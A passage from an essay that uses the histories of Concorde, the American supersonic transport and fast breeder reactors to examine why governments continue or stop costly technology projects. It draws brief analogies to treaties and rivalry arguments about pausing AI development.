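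After 1965 the government's lawyers saw only one safe way out, which was to get France to agree that there had been a "fundamental change of circumstance", a ground on which international law can release a state from a treaty. In 1968 Benn and his French counterpart agreed terms that in effect defined such a change. Until it happened, Britain had to avoid being seen to jeopardize the project, so a government that wanted to leave had to keep paying and sound enthusiastic. The Independent's *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde* reports that the Cabinet favored immediate withdrawal but feared that the International Court would award damages to France, and that Benn championed the aircraft in public while looking for a way to end it. By his own account, he was constantly trying to stop the Treasury from cancelling it. Concorde's first flight, in March 1969, didn't help those who wanted to leave.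 According to FlightGlobal's *How Concorde's flight impeded UK axe*, it was an influential consideration two weeks later, when the attorney general outlined the chances of cancelling Britain's part in the program.

The sales prospects were harder to defend than the engineering. By 1967, 16 airlines had taken 74 "options", but these only reserved a place in the delivery queue, and Sir George Edwards, who ran the British Aircraft Corporation, called them "phoney orders". *Reservations on Concorde*, a March 1971 newspaper report in Papers Past, described Heath's Cabinet as refusing to authorize production without clear evidence that airlines would buy. BOAC had just produced figures showing that it could fly the aircraft only at a loss. Yet in April 1972 the two governments confirmed production of 16 aircraft. The firm orders came that July, five from BOAC and four from Air France. The governments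 paying for the program owned both airlines, so these orders were almost worthless as a test of demand. In January 1973 Pan American and TWA dropped their options, and the rest of the market collapsed. The planned American rival had already been cancelled in 1971.

That year, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the two governments had committed themselves to completing the project in a single stage, with no break points at which either could withdraw. By early 1974, the legal route that Benn had opened finally seemed usable. A joint committee of British and French officials concluded that circumstances had fundamentally changed, because the market for Concorde had virtually disappeared, and that the aircraft was commercially unviable.

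### The 1974 figures

Labour returned to office that March, and Benn, again the responsible minister, inherited the officials' report. He published its figures, which Hansard (1974) prints in full. They give the expected net cost of each option to British public funds over the next four years. The last column adds the £90 million that British Airways, BOAC's successor, would have to invest if the program continued.

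| Option | Britain's share | With British Airways' investment |
|---|---|---|
| Stop production now | £80 million | £80 million |
| Finish 16 aircraft | £115–155 million | £205–245 million |
| Finish 19 aircraft, with larger fuel tanks | £130–200 million | £220–290 million |
| Build four a year and develop an improved version | £300–400 million | £390–490 million |
| Follow the manufacturers' full plan | £295–425 million | £385–515 million |

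Benn came close to applying the forward-looking test when he told the House that none of the development money would be recovered whatever happened. Stopping would save £125–165 million compared with finishing the 16 aircraft. The higher figure is the relevant one because it assumes that nobody would buy more than the nine already on order. Even that figure is too low, because it excludes interest and any losses British Airways made by flying the aircraft, which the airline thought might reach many millions of pounds a year.

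The estimated cost of stopping might also have been too low. The £80 million covered contractors' claims, redundancy and unemployment payments, but not damages to France. Finishing would have been cheaper only if those damages came to at least £125 million. That was possible if a court disregarded the officials' conclusion about the market, which didn't bind their governments. The French government hadn't given up, and had said in February that it would propose building three more aircraft.

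In July 1974 Wilson and the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to finish the 16 aircraft without committing to any more. This amounted to a partial stop, and it was the cheapest of the published options apart from stopping at once. The manufacturers had wanted to build 60 aircraft by the end of 1981 and expected demand for 130. Refusing them saved Britain roughly £180–270 million, by the officials' figures. Airline services began in January 1976.

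### Weighing the explanations

Self-justification can't explain what happened in 1965. Wilson and Jenkins had not started Concorde, had publicly doubted it, and could have blamed the whole loss on their opponents. Self-justification may have played a part later. Heath, who took office as prime minister in 1970, had sat in the Cabinet that approved the treaty. By 1974, Wilson and Benn had both kept the program alive in an earlier government, so they had their own decisions to defend.

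Sunk costs also explain the early decisions poorly, because Britain had spent at most £25 million when Labour tried to leave. By July 1974, it had spent about £880 million at that year's prices (Hansard, 1974). When an MP asked Benn that March about benefits to other industries, he replied that "half a generation of skill, effort and craftmanship" had gone into the work and that it must be treated with respect. That sounds like the sunk cost effect, although he may have thought the skills were still worth having. Nearness to completion may have mattered more, as it did in Conlon and Garland's experiments. Six aircraft had flown, and the Cabinet could finish the rest for less than it had spent in many earlier years combined.

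Jobs gave ministers a better reason to continue in 1974. Officials counted up to 21,000 jobs, 9,000 of them in Bristol, where Benn had his seat. Labour had no majority and expected another election soon. As a way to save jobs, finishing the 16 aircraft cost roughly £6,000–8,000 per job, and the work lasted only until the aircraft were finished. The cost of stopping already included redundancy and unemployment payments, so the government couldn't count them again. Benn later recalled telling the Cabinet that a quarter of a million jobs were at stake, more than ten times the figure his department had published.

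Britain's hope of joining the European Community helps to explain why it signed the treaty, but Charles de Gaulle, the French president, vetoed its application less than two months later. Britain still wanted to join and still wanted French goodwill, yet in 1969 Wilson's government pulled out of Airbus, another joint aircraft project with France. Lynch and Johnman note in *Technological Non-Co-operation* that the same government seriously considered leaving Concorde several times in the 1960s. If fear of offending the French had been enough to keep Britain in Concorde, it should have kept Britain in Airbus too. Airbus was at an earlier stage, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that the treaty, and not just diplomacy, helped keep Britain in Concorde.

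The treaty raised K, the cost of closing, without adding to V, the value of the finished aircraft. This was bad for a country that later wanted to leave, but it made the promise to continue credible. France could place contracts for its half of the work knowing that even a British government that disliked Concorde would find it expensive to withdraw. Leaving the size of the penalty unspecified may have strengthened the deterrent, because ministers had no figure to compare with the savings and lawyers could only warn them that it might be very large. If Benn was right about Macmillan's motives, the British had wanted the treaty to stop the French from withdrawing, but it ended up keeping Britain in the project.

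The treaty protected the project only as long as one partner wanted to continue. If both governments had wanted to stop, neither would have taken the other to court, and they could have dropped the treaty without penalty. The treaty didn't stop them from agreeing to build no more than 16 aircraft. A treaty binding states to stop developing AI would have the same weakness if all of them changed their minds.

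British papers are a better guide to London's reasons than to Paris's. The French didn't insist on everything. By 1966 they had given up the medium-range aircraft they wanted, and in 1974 they set aside the improved engine and wing that the manufacturers were asking for. But France never did anything that forced Britain to decide whether to sue.

### Henderson's verdict and the "Concorde fallacy"

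The best-known assessment of Concorde is *Two British Errors* (Henderson, 1977), which also examined the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a British design for nuclear power stations. Henderson had seen the Concorde program from inside as chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s. According to *When Missions Fail* (2023), he estimated that the two programs had together lost about £33 billion in 2023 prices. That figure includes the reactors, so it is not the loss on Concorde alone. It is also a retrospective total, which doesn't show whether Wilson should have stopped Concorde in 1974.

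Henderson put some of the blame on state engineers who favored the programs and monopolized the advice ministers received. This is only partly convincing for Concorde. Engineers led the committee that first recommended a supersonic airliner, in 1959, but ministers heard the case against Concorde quite often. Treasury ministers argued against it in Cabinet, and Douglas-Home's adviser told him that dropping it was probably the rational course. Henderson's paper has still had a long influence. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme* suggests that it may be behind the Treasury's continuing fear of large infrastructure projects.

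The phrase "Concorde fallacy" comes from biology. In 1972 Robert Trivers argued that a parent that has invested heavily in its young is less likely to desert them, because it has more to lose. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle objected in 1976 that natural selection should favor parents that respond to how much more effort their present young need, compared with starting again. A half-grown brood is worth staying for because it needs less further care than a new one would. Dawkins named the mistake of basing the decision on past investment after the airliner, which was then entering service.

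Some animals behave as if they were committing the Concorde fallacy. Female digger wasps stock burrows with paralyzed insects for their larvae, and sometimes two of them use the same burrow without knowing it. In 1980 Dawkins and Jane Brockmann reported that when two such wasps met and fought, how long each fought depended on how many insects she had brought herself, not on how many the burrow contained. This looks like the fallacy because the winner gets the whole store. But a wasp may have no way to count the whole store, in which case her own past effort is the best guide she has to its value. Wilson's Cabinet had better information in 1974, because officials had told it what each option would cost from then on.

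## The American supersonic transport: cancelled in 1971

The American supersonic transport began as a response to Concorde. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the Federal Aviation Agency, urged President John F. Kennedy to start a program in late 1962, around the time Britain and France signed their treaty to build Concorde. On June 4, 1963, Pan American announced that it had taken options on six Concordes, and the next day Kennedy said the government should help industry build a better aircraft. According to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, he told Congress that the government's share would not exceed $750 million. In March 1971 Congress stopped the program against President Richard Nixon's wishes. By then the government had spent $864 million, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, and no American supersonic transport had flown.

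### Conditions that nobody enforced

Kennedy's proposal, which Primack and von Hippel examine in *The Supersonic Transport*, set points at which the government could redirect or end the program. It named three dangers: unsolvable technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. A sonic boom is the bang people hear when a supersonic aircraft's shock wave reaches them. It follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route, in a strip up to 50 miles wide.

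Two of the three dangers looked serious early on. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST program". In 1964 the FAA and the Air Force subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for months. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) reports that 90% of residents polled in the first three months thought they could live with the booms, but only 73% still thought so by the end. These booms were weaker than an SST's would have been, and none came at night.

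On the last day of 1966 the government chose Boeing to build two prototypes, with engines from General Electric. Boeing's design had "swing wings", which would extend for takeoff and landing and fold back for supersonic flight. The machinery to hold and move them proved too heavy, and in 1968 Boeing switched to a fixed wing. The FAA could now accept a less economical aircraft, accept a bigger and louder one, or cancel the program, and it chose the bigger aircraft. Kennedy's proposal had called for an aircraft of 350,000 pounds, and the new design weighed 750,000. The sonic boom during acceleration was now expected to reach 3.5 pounds per square foot, above the earlier limit of 2. The original proposal had likened a boom of 2.5 to an explosion or thunder at close range.

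The physicist Richard Garwin later told Congress that each time Boeing missed its specifications, the FAA issued easier ones. Kennedy's conditions were triggers in the sense used earlier, but he hadn't said how much public disturbance would be too much, and the agency running the program could keep revising the standards.

### Nixon's two reviews

Nixon took office in January 1969, the month Boeing's revised design was due, and ordered two reviews, one by a committee of senior officials and the other by outside technical experts led by Garwin of IBM. The committee's panels found "a large element of doubt" about whether the SST could compete with ordinary jets, and reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. The outside experts recommended ending the development contracts and withdrawing government support from the prototypes.

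In September Nixon announced that he would go ahead, because he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport". His only concession was a promise that the aircraft wouldn't fly at supersonic speed over the country. Primack and von Hippel judge that all three of Kennedy's dangers had materialized by then. Self-justification is a poor explanation for Nixon's choice, since two Democratic presidents had built up the program and he could have blamed them for the loss. He may simply have thought that leadership in aviation was worth the money. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had advised against further subsidy that March, but he defended the decision once Nixon had made it, telling a congressman who asked why that he was "a soldier".

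The administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss got the officials' papers released in the autumn of 1969, but the Garwin report stayed secret, and the director of the campaign group Friends of the Earth sued for a copy. A district court ruled that the White House science office wasn't an "agency" covered by the Freedom of Information Act. An appeals court reversed the ruling on April 13, 1971, three weeks after Congress had cut off funding. The report was out by August, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971).

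The secrecy probably mattered less than it seems. Garwin testified against the SST in May 1970, though without the report. The officials' papers, which were nearly as damaging, were already public when the Senate voted 58 to 22 in December 1969 to keep funding the aircraft.

### How Congress changed its mind

The Senate counts below come from Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Most of the House counts come from *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974), and other accounts differ slightly on some of them.

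| Date | Chamber | Question | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 1969 | Senate | Delete the year's funds | 58 | 22 |
| May 27, 1970 | House | Block a vote on deleting $290 million | 176 | 162 |
| December 3, 1970 | Senate | Delete $290 million | 41 | 52 |
| December 8, 1970 | House | Accept the Senate's cut | 213 | 174 |
| March 18, 1971 | House | Delete the remaining funds | 203 | 217 |
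| March 24, 1971 | Senate | Restore them | 46 | 51 |
| May 12, 1971 | House | Revive the program | 201 | 195 |
| May 19, 1971 | Senate | Strike out the revival money | 37 | 58 |

The Senate turned against the SST within a single Congress, so many senators must have changed their minds. The 1970 election did not change the balance. Time's *THE CONGRESS* reports that seven of the 11 new senators voted against the aircraft, as had seven of the 11 they replaced. In the House, a new rule in 1971 put members' names on record in votes on amendments, and Bell thinks this hurt the SST. But the House had supported it in a roll call the previous December, so publicity can't be the whole explanation.

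The first organized opposition formed over the sonic boom. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it from his home. The League grew to about 4,000 members. Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that the boom was the key to the opponents' victory. Nixon's promise to keep supersonic flights away from land should have weakened this objection, but it also shrank the market. Boeing had thought it could sell up to 1,200 aircraft without restrictions, but about 500 if they could fly supersonically only over water.

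Airport noise affected people who would never hear a sonic boom. Garwin told Congress in 1970 that one SST would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The FAA had given noise little weight when it chose General Electric's engine over a quieter one from Pratt & Whitney. Early in 1971 the acoustics expert Leo Beranek concluded that production aircraft could meet the noise limits, but by then the opposition was much broader.

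Concerns about the upper atmosphere were the last objection to emerge and rested on the least settled science. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, warned that water vapor from 500 supersonic aircraft could destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Shortly before the 1971 votes, the atmospheric physicist James McDonald estimated that the damage could cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Within months, new research showed that water vapor had almost no effect on ozone. The chemist Harold Johnston then calculated that nitrogen oxides from the engines could destroy up to half the ozone over the country. So the opponents had some reason to worry about ozone, but Congress had heard a good deal about water vapor, when the more serious concern was nitrogen oxides.

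The economic case against the SST drew in people who didn't care much about the other objections. More than a dozen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, opposed it. Senator William Proxmire, its most persistent opponent, complained that the government wanted $290 million for a few jet-setters while spending $204 million on urban mass transit. The Department of Transportation sent congressmen a map of the subcontracts their states could expect. George Eads, a Princeton economist, answered with a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back, which appealed to the same local interests that had protected the program.

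In 1974, Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress to find out which arguments had influenced the decision. He concluded that neither cost nor the environment would have been enough alone to end the program. His evidence depends on who replied and what they remembered, but the conclusion is plausible. Invention & Technology says the final debates were almost entirely about economics. That doesn't contradict him, because the sonic boom had become a reason to expect poor sales.

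### The two-thirds argument

The government planned to spend $1.3 billion on building and testing the two prototypes. By March 1971 it had spent about two-thirds of that, and Senator Milton Young of North Dakota argued that stopping would waste the money. The economist Paul Samuelson advised senators to cut their losses, arguing that if wasting $800 million was a good reason to continue, wasting $1.8 billion would be a far stronger one.

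Young's argument resembles the one Senator Denton made ten years later for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, but Young's failed. One reason may be that the program was less than two-thirds of the way to an airliner, although two-thirds of the money had been spent. The remaining third would produce only two test aircraft, even if everything went well. If people respond more to how close a project is to completion than to how much has been spent on it, as Conlon and Garland found, the pressure to continue the SST would have been weak.

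The available figures don't support the administration's further claim that stopping would cost more than finishing the prototypes. The Aerospace Industries Association, which spoke for the manufacturers, said that finishing would take some $300 million more over two years, and the government's own budget implied about $440 million. The Senate voted $155.8 million in closing costs in May, while the House, according to The Press' *S.S.T. MOVE* (1971), agreed to only $97.3 million. The $58.5 million difference between the two equals what airlines had paid to reserve delivery positions, and Congress later refunded that money.

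Closing the program would cost about $156 million, so finishing the prototypes was worthwhile only if they would be worth more than roughly $150–280 million. That depended on whether they led to a successful airliner. The government would recover its investment only after Boeing had sold 300 aircraft, and Representative Brooks pointed out in the Congressional Record (1971) that the government would receive royalties only on a design that met certain specifications, such as titanium construction. The 747 had also brought Boeing close to bankruptcy, and the company could not finance production. Airlines had reserved 122 aircraft, but their deposits came to only about 1% of the likely price.

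Supporters tried to calm environmental fears by saying that Congress was voting only on two prototypes. Bell notes that this undercut their promise of royalties, because the government couldn't count on 300 sales if the tests might well lead to cancellation.

The cancellation put about 13,000 people out of work during a recession that had already devastated Seattle, Boeing's home city. Protecting jobs was a respectable reason for a congressman to vote for the SST, though critics replied that building the prototypes would employ relatively few people.

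### The attempted revival

The votes in March cut off the money, and although a later bill could have restored it, the contractors didn't wait for one. After the Senate vote, the Boeing executive in charge told a reporter, "We are out of the S.S.T.," and said that layoffs of up to 5,000 workers might begin in about a week. The Aviation Week issue *April 5, 1971* (1971) reported a surge in layoffs and fading hopes of a rescue.

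A supplementary spending bill contained $85.3 million to close the program. On May 12 Representative Edward Boland proposed using the money to continue building the prototypes instead. He had the support of the White House and, according to The Harvard Crimson, the leaders of both parties in the House. His amendment passed by 201 to 195, and supporters won a second vote by 201 to 197. In *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon urged the Senate to follow and repeated a pledge not to begin production until all environmental concerns had been satisfied.

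Eight weeks after their victory in March, opponents lost in the House largely because they couldn't reassemble their majority. Supporters had two fewer votes than in March, but opponents had 22 fewer, and the League of Conservation Voters' *SST II* (1971) lists 37 members as not voting.

Boeing's chairman, William Allen, then estimated that a revival would require new contracts and another $500 million to $1 billion. The $85.3 million that the House had voted would have covered at most about a sixth of that. Several wavering senators withdrew their support. *Invention & Technology* places Allen's remarks after "the May 1971 debacle", but they could have influenced senators only if he made them before the Senate voted on May 19. That day the Senate rejected the revival by 58 to 37, a margin of 21 votes compared with five in March. It then voted 92 to 3 to approve payments to close the program,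 as The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reported, so nearly all the SST's remaining supporters had accepted that it was over.

It isn't clear whether Allen's range included the $300–440 million that finishing the prototypes would have cost in March. If it did, the restart cost was between $60 million and $700 million. If it didn't, the restart cost was the whole $500 million to $1 billion. Even the lower range is large for a stop of eight weeks.

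Allen wasn't a neutral witness, though. Boeing was short of cash, and new contracts would have let it ask for better terms or get out of a project it no longer wanted. Representative John McFall, who had tried to save the SST, complained that Boeing and General Electric "seemed to welcome the cancellations". The high estimate may have reflected Boeing's reluctance as much as the cost of rehiring engineers. This made little difference to the senators, who couldn't revive the program without Boeing.

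The Senate might have refused anyway, since it had already voted against the SST twice. But three changed votes would have reversed its March decision, and the House had just reversed its own. Supporters could have challenged the cancellation at every spending bill, but the restart cost probably convinced most people that it wasn't worth trying. Congress paid for some research to preserve what the engineers had learned. Boeing's full-size mockup went to a Florida promoter, who displayed it as a roadside attraction.

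### The race with Concorde and the Tu-144

Until the program's last day, supporters made the same argument that had started it. If America didn't build an SST, they said, airlines would buy Concorde or the Soviet Tu-144, and the country would lose exports, jobs and its lead in aviation. In March 1971 Treasury Secretary John Connally told senators that an American SST would improve the trade balance by up to $22 billion over 20 years. That month a full-page newspaper advertisement showed a Tu-144 under the words "Announcing International SST Service", although the Soviet aircraft was not yet in service.

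For the argument from foreign competition to hold, rivals had to finish their aircraft, airlines had to want those aircraft in large numbers, and entering the market late had to be costly. The rivals did finish. But the officials who reviewed the program for Nixon in 1969 already thought Concorde's viability "very much in doubt" because of its noise and operating cost. They also expected an American SST to worsen the balance of payments, since faster flights would tempt more Americans to spend money abroad.

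There was some reason to doubt that being late would do much harm. Eads reminded Congress that it had heard the same warning after the Second World War, when Britain was developing the Comet, the first jet airliner. The Comet was expensive to run, several broke up in flight, and the American jets that followed took the market. Representative H. R. Gross suggested letting the British and French take the risk again, and copying Concorde if it succeeded.

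Concorde never found a buyer beyond the British and French state airlines, which retired it in 2003. A Soviet Tu-144 broke up in the air at the Paris Air Show in 1973. Aeroflot carried passengers on the type only between Moscow and Alma-Ata, from November 1977 to June 1978. Halaby, who had done more than almost anyone to start the American program, said a few years after its cancellation that an American SST "would have been a financial disaster for all concerned".

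Some of this was luck, because nobody voting in 1971 could have known how far fuel prices would rise in the next few years. The United States also had unusual influence over its rivals' sales. In 1972 the FAA banned commercial jets from making sonic booms over American land, which closed routes across the country to Concorde. But officials had described the main weaknesses of supersonic airliners to Nixon in 1969, two years before the vote.

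Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued their supersonic programs after the American cancellation. The United States lost little by stopping alone because the market turned out to be worth very little. If Concorde had sold well, the United States would have had to pay Allen's restart cost to get back in. People who cite rivalry as a reason not to pause AI would reject the assumption that AI will prove to be worth as little.

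## Fast breeder reactors in the United States, France, Germany and Japan

On June 4, 1971, President Nixon told Congress that his highest energy priority was to demonstrate a fast breeder reactor by 1980. Breeders make more nuclear fuel than they use, and France, Germany and Japan were developing them too. All four countries later abandoned a large breeder project. Congress stopped the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee in 1983, when workers had barely cleared the site. Germany finished its reactor at Kalkar but abandoned it in 1991 without loading fuel. France closed Superphénix in 1997 after it had run poorly for 11 years. Japan kept Monju for two decades after a sodium leak, then gave it up in 2016.

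### The case for breeders

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that ordinary reactors split to release energy. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium-239 when it absorbs a neutron. Reactors can split plutonium-239 too. Ordinary reactors make some plutonium this way, but not enough to replace the uranium-235 they use up. A breeder ends up with more plutonium than it started with, because its plutonium-rich core is surrounded by a blanket of uranium-238 that catches escaping neutrons. Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010) write in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* that breeders could in principle get a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium. The surplus plutonium could also start up more breeders.

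The neutrons have to stay fast because plutonium releases the most new neutrons when fast ones split it. Water would slow them down, so designers used liquid sodium as the coolant. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and sodium leaks caused long shutdowns at Superphénix and Monju.

In the early 1970s, planners expected to need breeders soon. American electricity use had been growing by 7% a year. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) projected that the United States would have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008, but thought the country's uranium could support fewer than 1,000 gigawatts of ordinary reactors. Between 1973 and 1976 the price of uranium rose from $6 to $40 a pound. André Giraud, head of France's atomic energy commission, predicted in 1976 that the world would have 540 commercial breeders by 2000.

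Growth in electricity demand then slowed sharply, and by 2008 the United States had only about 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. Uranium also proved much more abundant than planners had thought. By the time Superphénix started up in 1985, the price of uranium had fallen back to $15 a pound.

Even expensive uranium would not have made breeders competitive, because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. At $130 a kilogram, well above its usual price, uranium adds about 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour from an ordinary reactor. Cochran and colleagues estimate that a breeder would cost at least 25% more to build, which adds about 1.3 cents. Electricity from a breeder that needed no uranium would therefore still cost about a cent more per kilowatt-hour. Uranium would have to cost about $560 a kilogram for the breeder to break even, not counting the cost of reprocessing, the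 chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel.

Cochran and colleagues wrote for an arms-control group, and some of them had opposed American breeders since the 1970s. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote their chapter on Russia, did not share the group's pessimism about the technology. Even so, their cost figures would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result.

### Clinch River

According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Nixon backed a breeder reactor less for its commercial prospects than to win votes with government-funded jobs and show his commitment to big science.

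In 1972 the AEC estimated the cost of Clinch River at $699 million. A group of electric utilities promised $257 million, and the law limited the government's share to half the capital cost. Congress removed that limit in 1975, so taxpayers bore nearly all the later increases. In 1977 the House rejected by ten votes a proposal to make industry pay at least half of any costs above $2.5 billion, according to the League of Conservation Voters.

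The table lists the main votes alongside the official cost estimates at the time. The vote counts come from scorecards published by the League of Conservation Voters, which opposed the reactor.

| Date | Chamber | For the reactor | Against | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | House | 227 | 136 | $1.7–1.9 billion |
| 1975 | Senate | 66 | 30 | $1.7–1.9 billion |
| 1977 | Senate | 48 | 37 | $2.2 billion |
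| September 1977 | House | 246 | 162 | $2.2 billion |
| July 1981 | House | 206 | 186 | $3.2 billion |
| November 1981 | Senate | 48 | 46 | $3.2 billion |
| December 1982 | Senate | 49 | 48 | about $3.6 billion |
| October 1983 | Senate | 40 | 56 | about $4 billion |

The cost estimate rose almost sixfold between 1972 and 1983. Consumer prices more than doubled over the same period, so in real terms the estimate rose to roughly two and a half times its 1972 level.

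Jimmy Carter tried to cancel Clinch River soon after he became president in 1977. India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 using plutonium it had separated with American help, and Carter wanted to discourage the use of plutonium as a fuel. His advisers also told him that the AEC had greatly exaggerated both the growth of nuclear power and the uranium shortage that would result. He suspended licensing, which prevented construction, but Congress kept funding the project. In November he vetoed the bill, the first veto of his presidency. Clinch River got $150 million for 1978 anyway, according to The Harvard Crimson. Carter later complained, in the *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement* held by The American Presidency Project, that the government was "compelled to spend $15 million per month" on a reactor it didn't need.

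For four years, Clinch River had money but no permission to build, and its managers ordered parts and stored them in warehouses. By September 1983, the project had spent $1.66 billion and needed another $2.5 billion, according to *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983), a statement from GAO, Congress's audit office. Past spending can justify finishing a poor project by reducing the remaining cost, but Clinch River's remaining cost was about 50% higher than the 1972 estimate for the whole project, even after adjusting for inflation.

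Ronald Reagan restarted licensing of the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1981, but by then many conservatives had turned against it. That May a House committee voted 22 to 18 to cut off its funding, and The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor* reported that House conservatives considered it a costly boondoggle. Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, had opposed it as a congressman. In 1982 Henry Sokolski calculated for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that breeders would pay only if uranium cost nearly 18 times as much as it did. He then joined the staff of Senator Gordon Humphrey, a New Hampshire Republican who led the fight against the reactor in the Senate. *Perils of Clinch River*, a 1982 article, noted that the audit office now thought finishing the reactor might cost as much as $7.5 billion more.

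In December 1982 the House removed the reactor's funding and the Senate restored it by one vote. Congress then let the project continue on condition that the Department of Energy "vigorously explore" ways to raise more private money. The department's plan asked Congress to appropriate $1.5 billion at once, which would have ended the annual votes. Private sources would supply another $1 billion, mostly through a loan that the project would repay by selling federally guaranteed bonds. The $1 billion also included $175 million that the utilities already owed. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that, because of tax breaks, the plan would cost the Treasury nearly $250 million more than paying for the reactor directly. Supporters had a chance to show that investors believed in breeders, but they could attract investors only by removing almost all the risk.

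The Senate debated the plan on October 26, 1983. According to the Congressional Record (1983), Senator Alan Simpson of Wyoming, a Republican who strongly supported nuclear power, had heard the argument that stopping would waste $1.6 billion and cost another $500 million in closing costs. He called this the "distorted logic" behind many bad projects and said he would vote no. Only the $500 million belongs in a forward-looking test, because the $1.6 billion had already been spent. Finishing would cost $2.5 billion, which was $2 billion more than stopping, so it was worthwhile only if the completed reactor would be worth more than $2 billion. The reactor would have been a small power station, and its backers wanted a federal guarantee in case its earnings couldn't repay about $1 billion in bonds.

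The Senate rejected the money by 56 votes to 40. Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Republican majority leader, had protected the project for years, and Humphrey said that only Baker's personal popularity had kept it alive. Humphrey made it easier to vote against Baker by describing his own motion as procedural, since the project's supporters could still seek the money in another bill. Baker had announced in January that he would not seek re-election, which may have weakened his influence over his colleagues.

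Carter already had the evidence about uranium and electricity demand in 1977, so it can't explain why the project ended in 1983. The growing cost helped to create a coalition that Carter had lacked, in which the Heritage Foundation and The Wall Street Journal agreed with environmental groups. No accident caused the project to end. Cochran and colleagues conclude that safety mattered less than economics and the fear that nuclear weapons would spread.

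Contracts may explain why the project lasted as long as it did. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), which includes Clinch River and the SST among its six cases, Linda Cohen and Roger Noll argue that large contracts give a program a constituency in Congress, which keeps paying for it after the economic case has gone. Some of what happened at Clinch River fits this. Frank Church, a liberal senator from Idaho, where the government had a large reactor laboratory, attacked Carter's policy. In 1983 the administration was seeking votes from the Congressional Black Caucus, while one caucus member pressed for $150 million of the work to go to minority-owned firms. Humphrey said virtually every supporter he could recall had some stake in the reactor. He accused an Energy Department official of having a "great psychological stake" in it after years of work.

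But a link between contracts and votes would not prove that the contracts changed anyone's mind, since reactor companies may cluster in places that already favor nuclear power. The contracts probably delayed the end of the Clinch River reactor but couldn't prevent it, and support fell as orders accumulated. The Senate backed the project by more than two to one in 1975, when few parts were on order, and rejected it when most had been ordered or delivered.

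### Kalkar, Superphénix and Monju

The other three countries had spent much more by the time they stopped because they finished their reactors. All three projects are well-known failures, so larger samples of terminated nuclear projects are a better guide to what is typical.

| Reactor | Spending | Operating record | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar | about $2.6 billion | none | a state government refused permits; a federal minister gave up in 1991 |
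| Superphénix | about 65 billion francs, including expected cleanup | under 7% of capacity from 1986 to 1996 | Lionel Jospin's new government, 1997 |
| Monju | over 1 trillion yen | 250 days | Shinzo Abe's cabinet, 2016 |

Builders worked on Kalkar from 1973 to 1985. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Social Democrats, who governed the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, called for an end to nuclear power. That July the state refused the permit to load fuel. It cited technical problems, according to ATOMICA (1998), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia, while the party also argued that electricity demand was falling. The federal government helped pay to keep the finished plant ready for almost five years, until its research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, ended the project in March 1991. Deutscher Bundestag's *Schneller Brüter/Kalkar* (1991), a government answer to parliament, put federal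 spending at about 3.6 billion marks. The total in the table comes from the Los Angeles Times' *$2.6-Billion Nuclear Energy Plan Shelved*.

Kalkar never opened, so heavy spending and nearness to completion don't always decide whether a project continues. Even the forward-looking test may have favored opening it, because so little remained to be paid. Marth, in *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history from the research center that founded the project, says that it ended for political reasons. This is right about the immediate cause. The state government could refuse the permit without having to explain why the federal government had wasted its money. The Chernobyl accident revealed little about Kalkar's design, because the reactors were of different kinds, but it changed what the party in charge of the permit was willing to accept. That party, the Social Democrats,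 had led the federal government when construction began, so its earlier decision didn't prevent a reversal.

Like Britain with Concorde, Germany had foreign partners. It asked Belgium and the Netherlands to accept the decision and give up any claims, and the Belgian government demanded compensation, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Definitief einde Kalkar*. The project ended despite the prospect of a dispute. The site became an amusement park because demolishing the plant would have cost an estimated €75 million, according to KuLaDig (2012), a German heritage database.

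Superphénix did produce electricity. In 1976 a council under President Giscard d'Estaing decided to build it, with Italian and German utilities as minority partners. It joined the grid in January 1986. The next year its operators found a sodium leak in the fuel storage tank and couldn't repair it. Air contaminated the sodium in 1990, and the roof of the turbine hall collapsed under snow that December. In 1991 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, cancelled the reactor's license to restart. The reactor received a new license in 1994 but had to stop again within months because of a gas leak.

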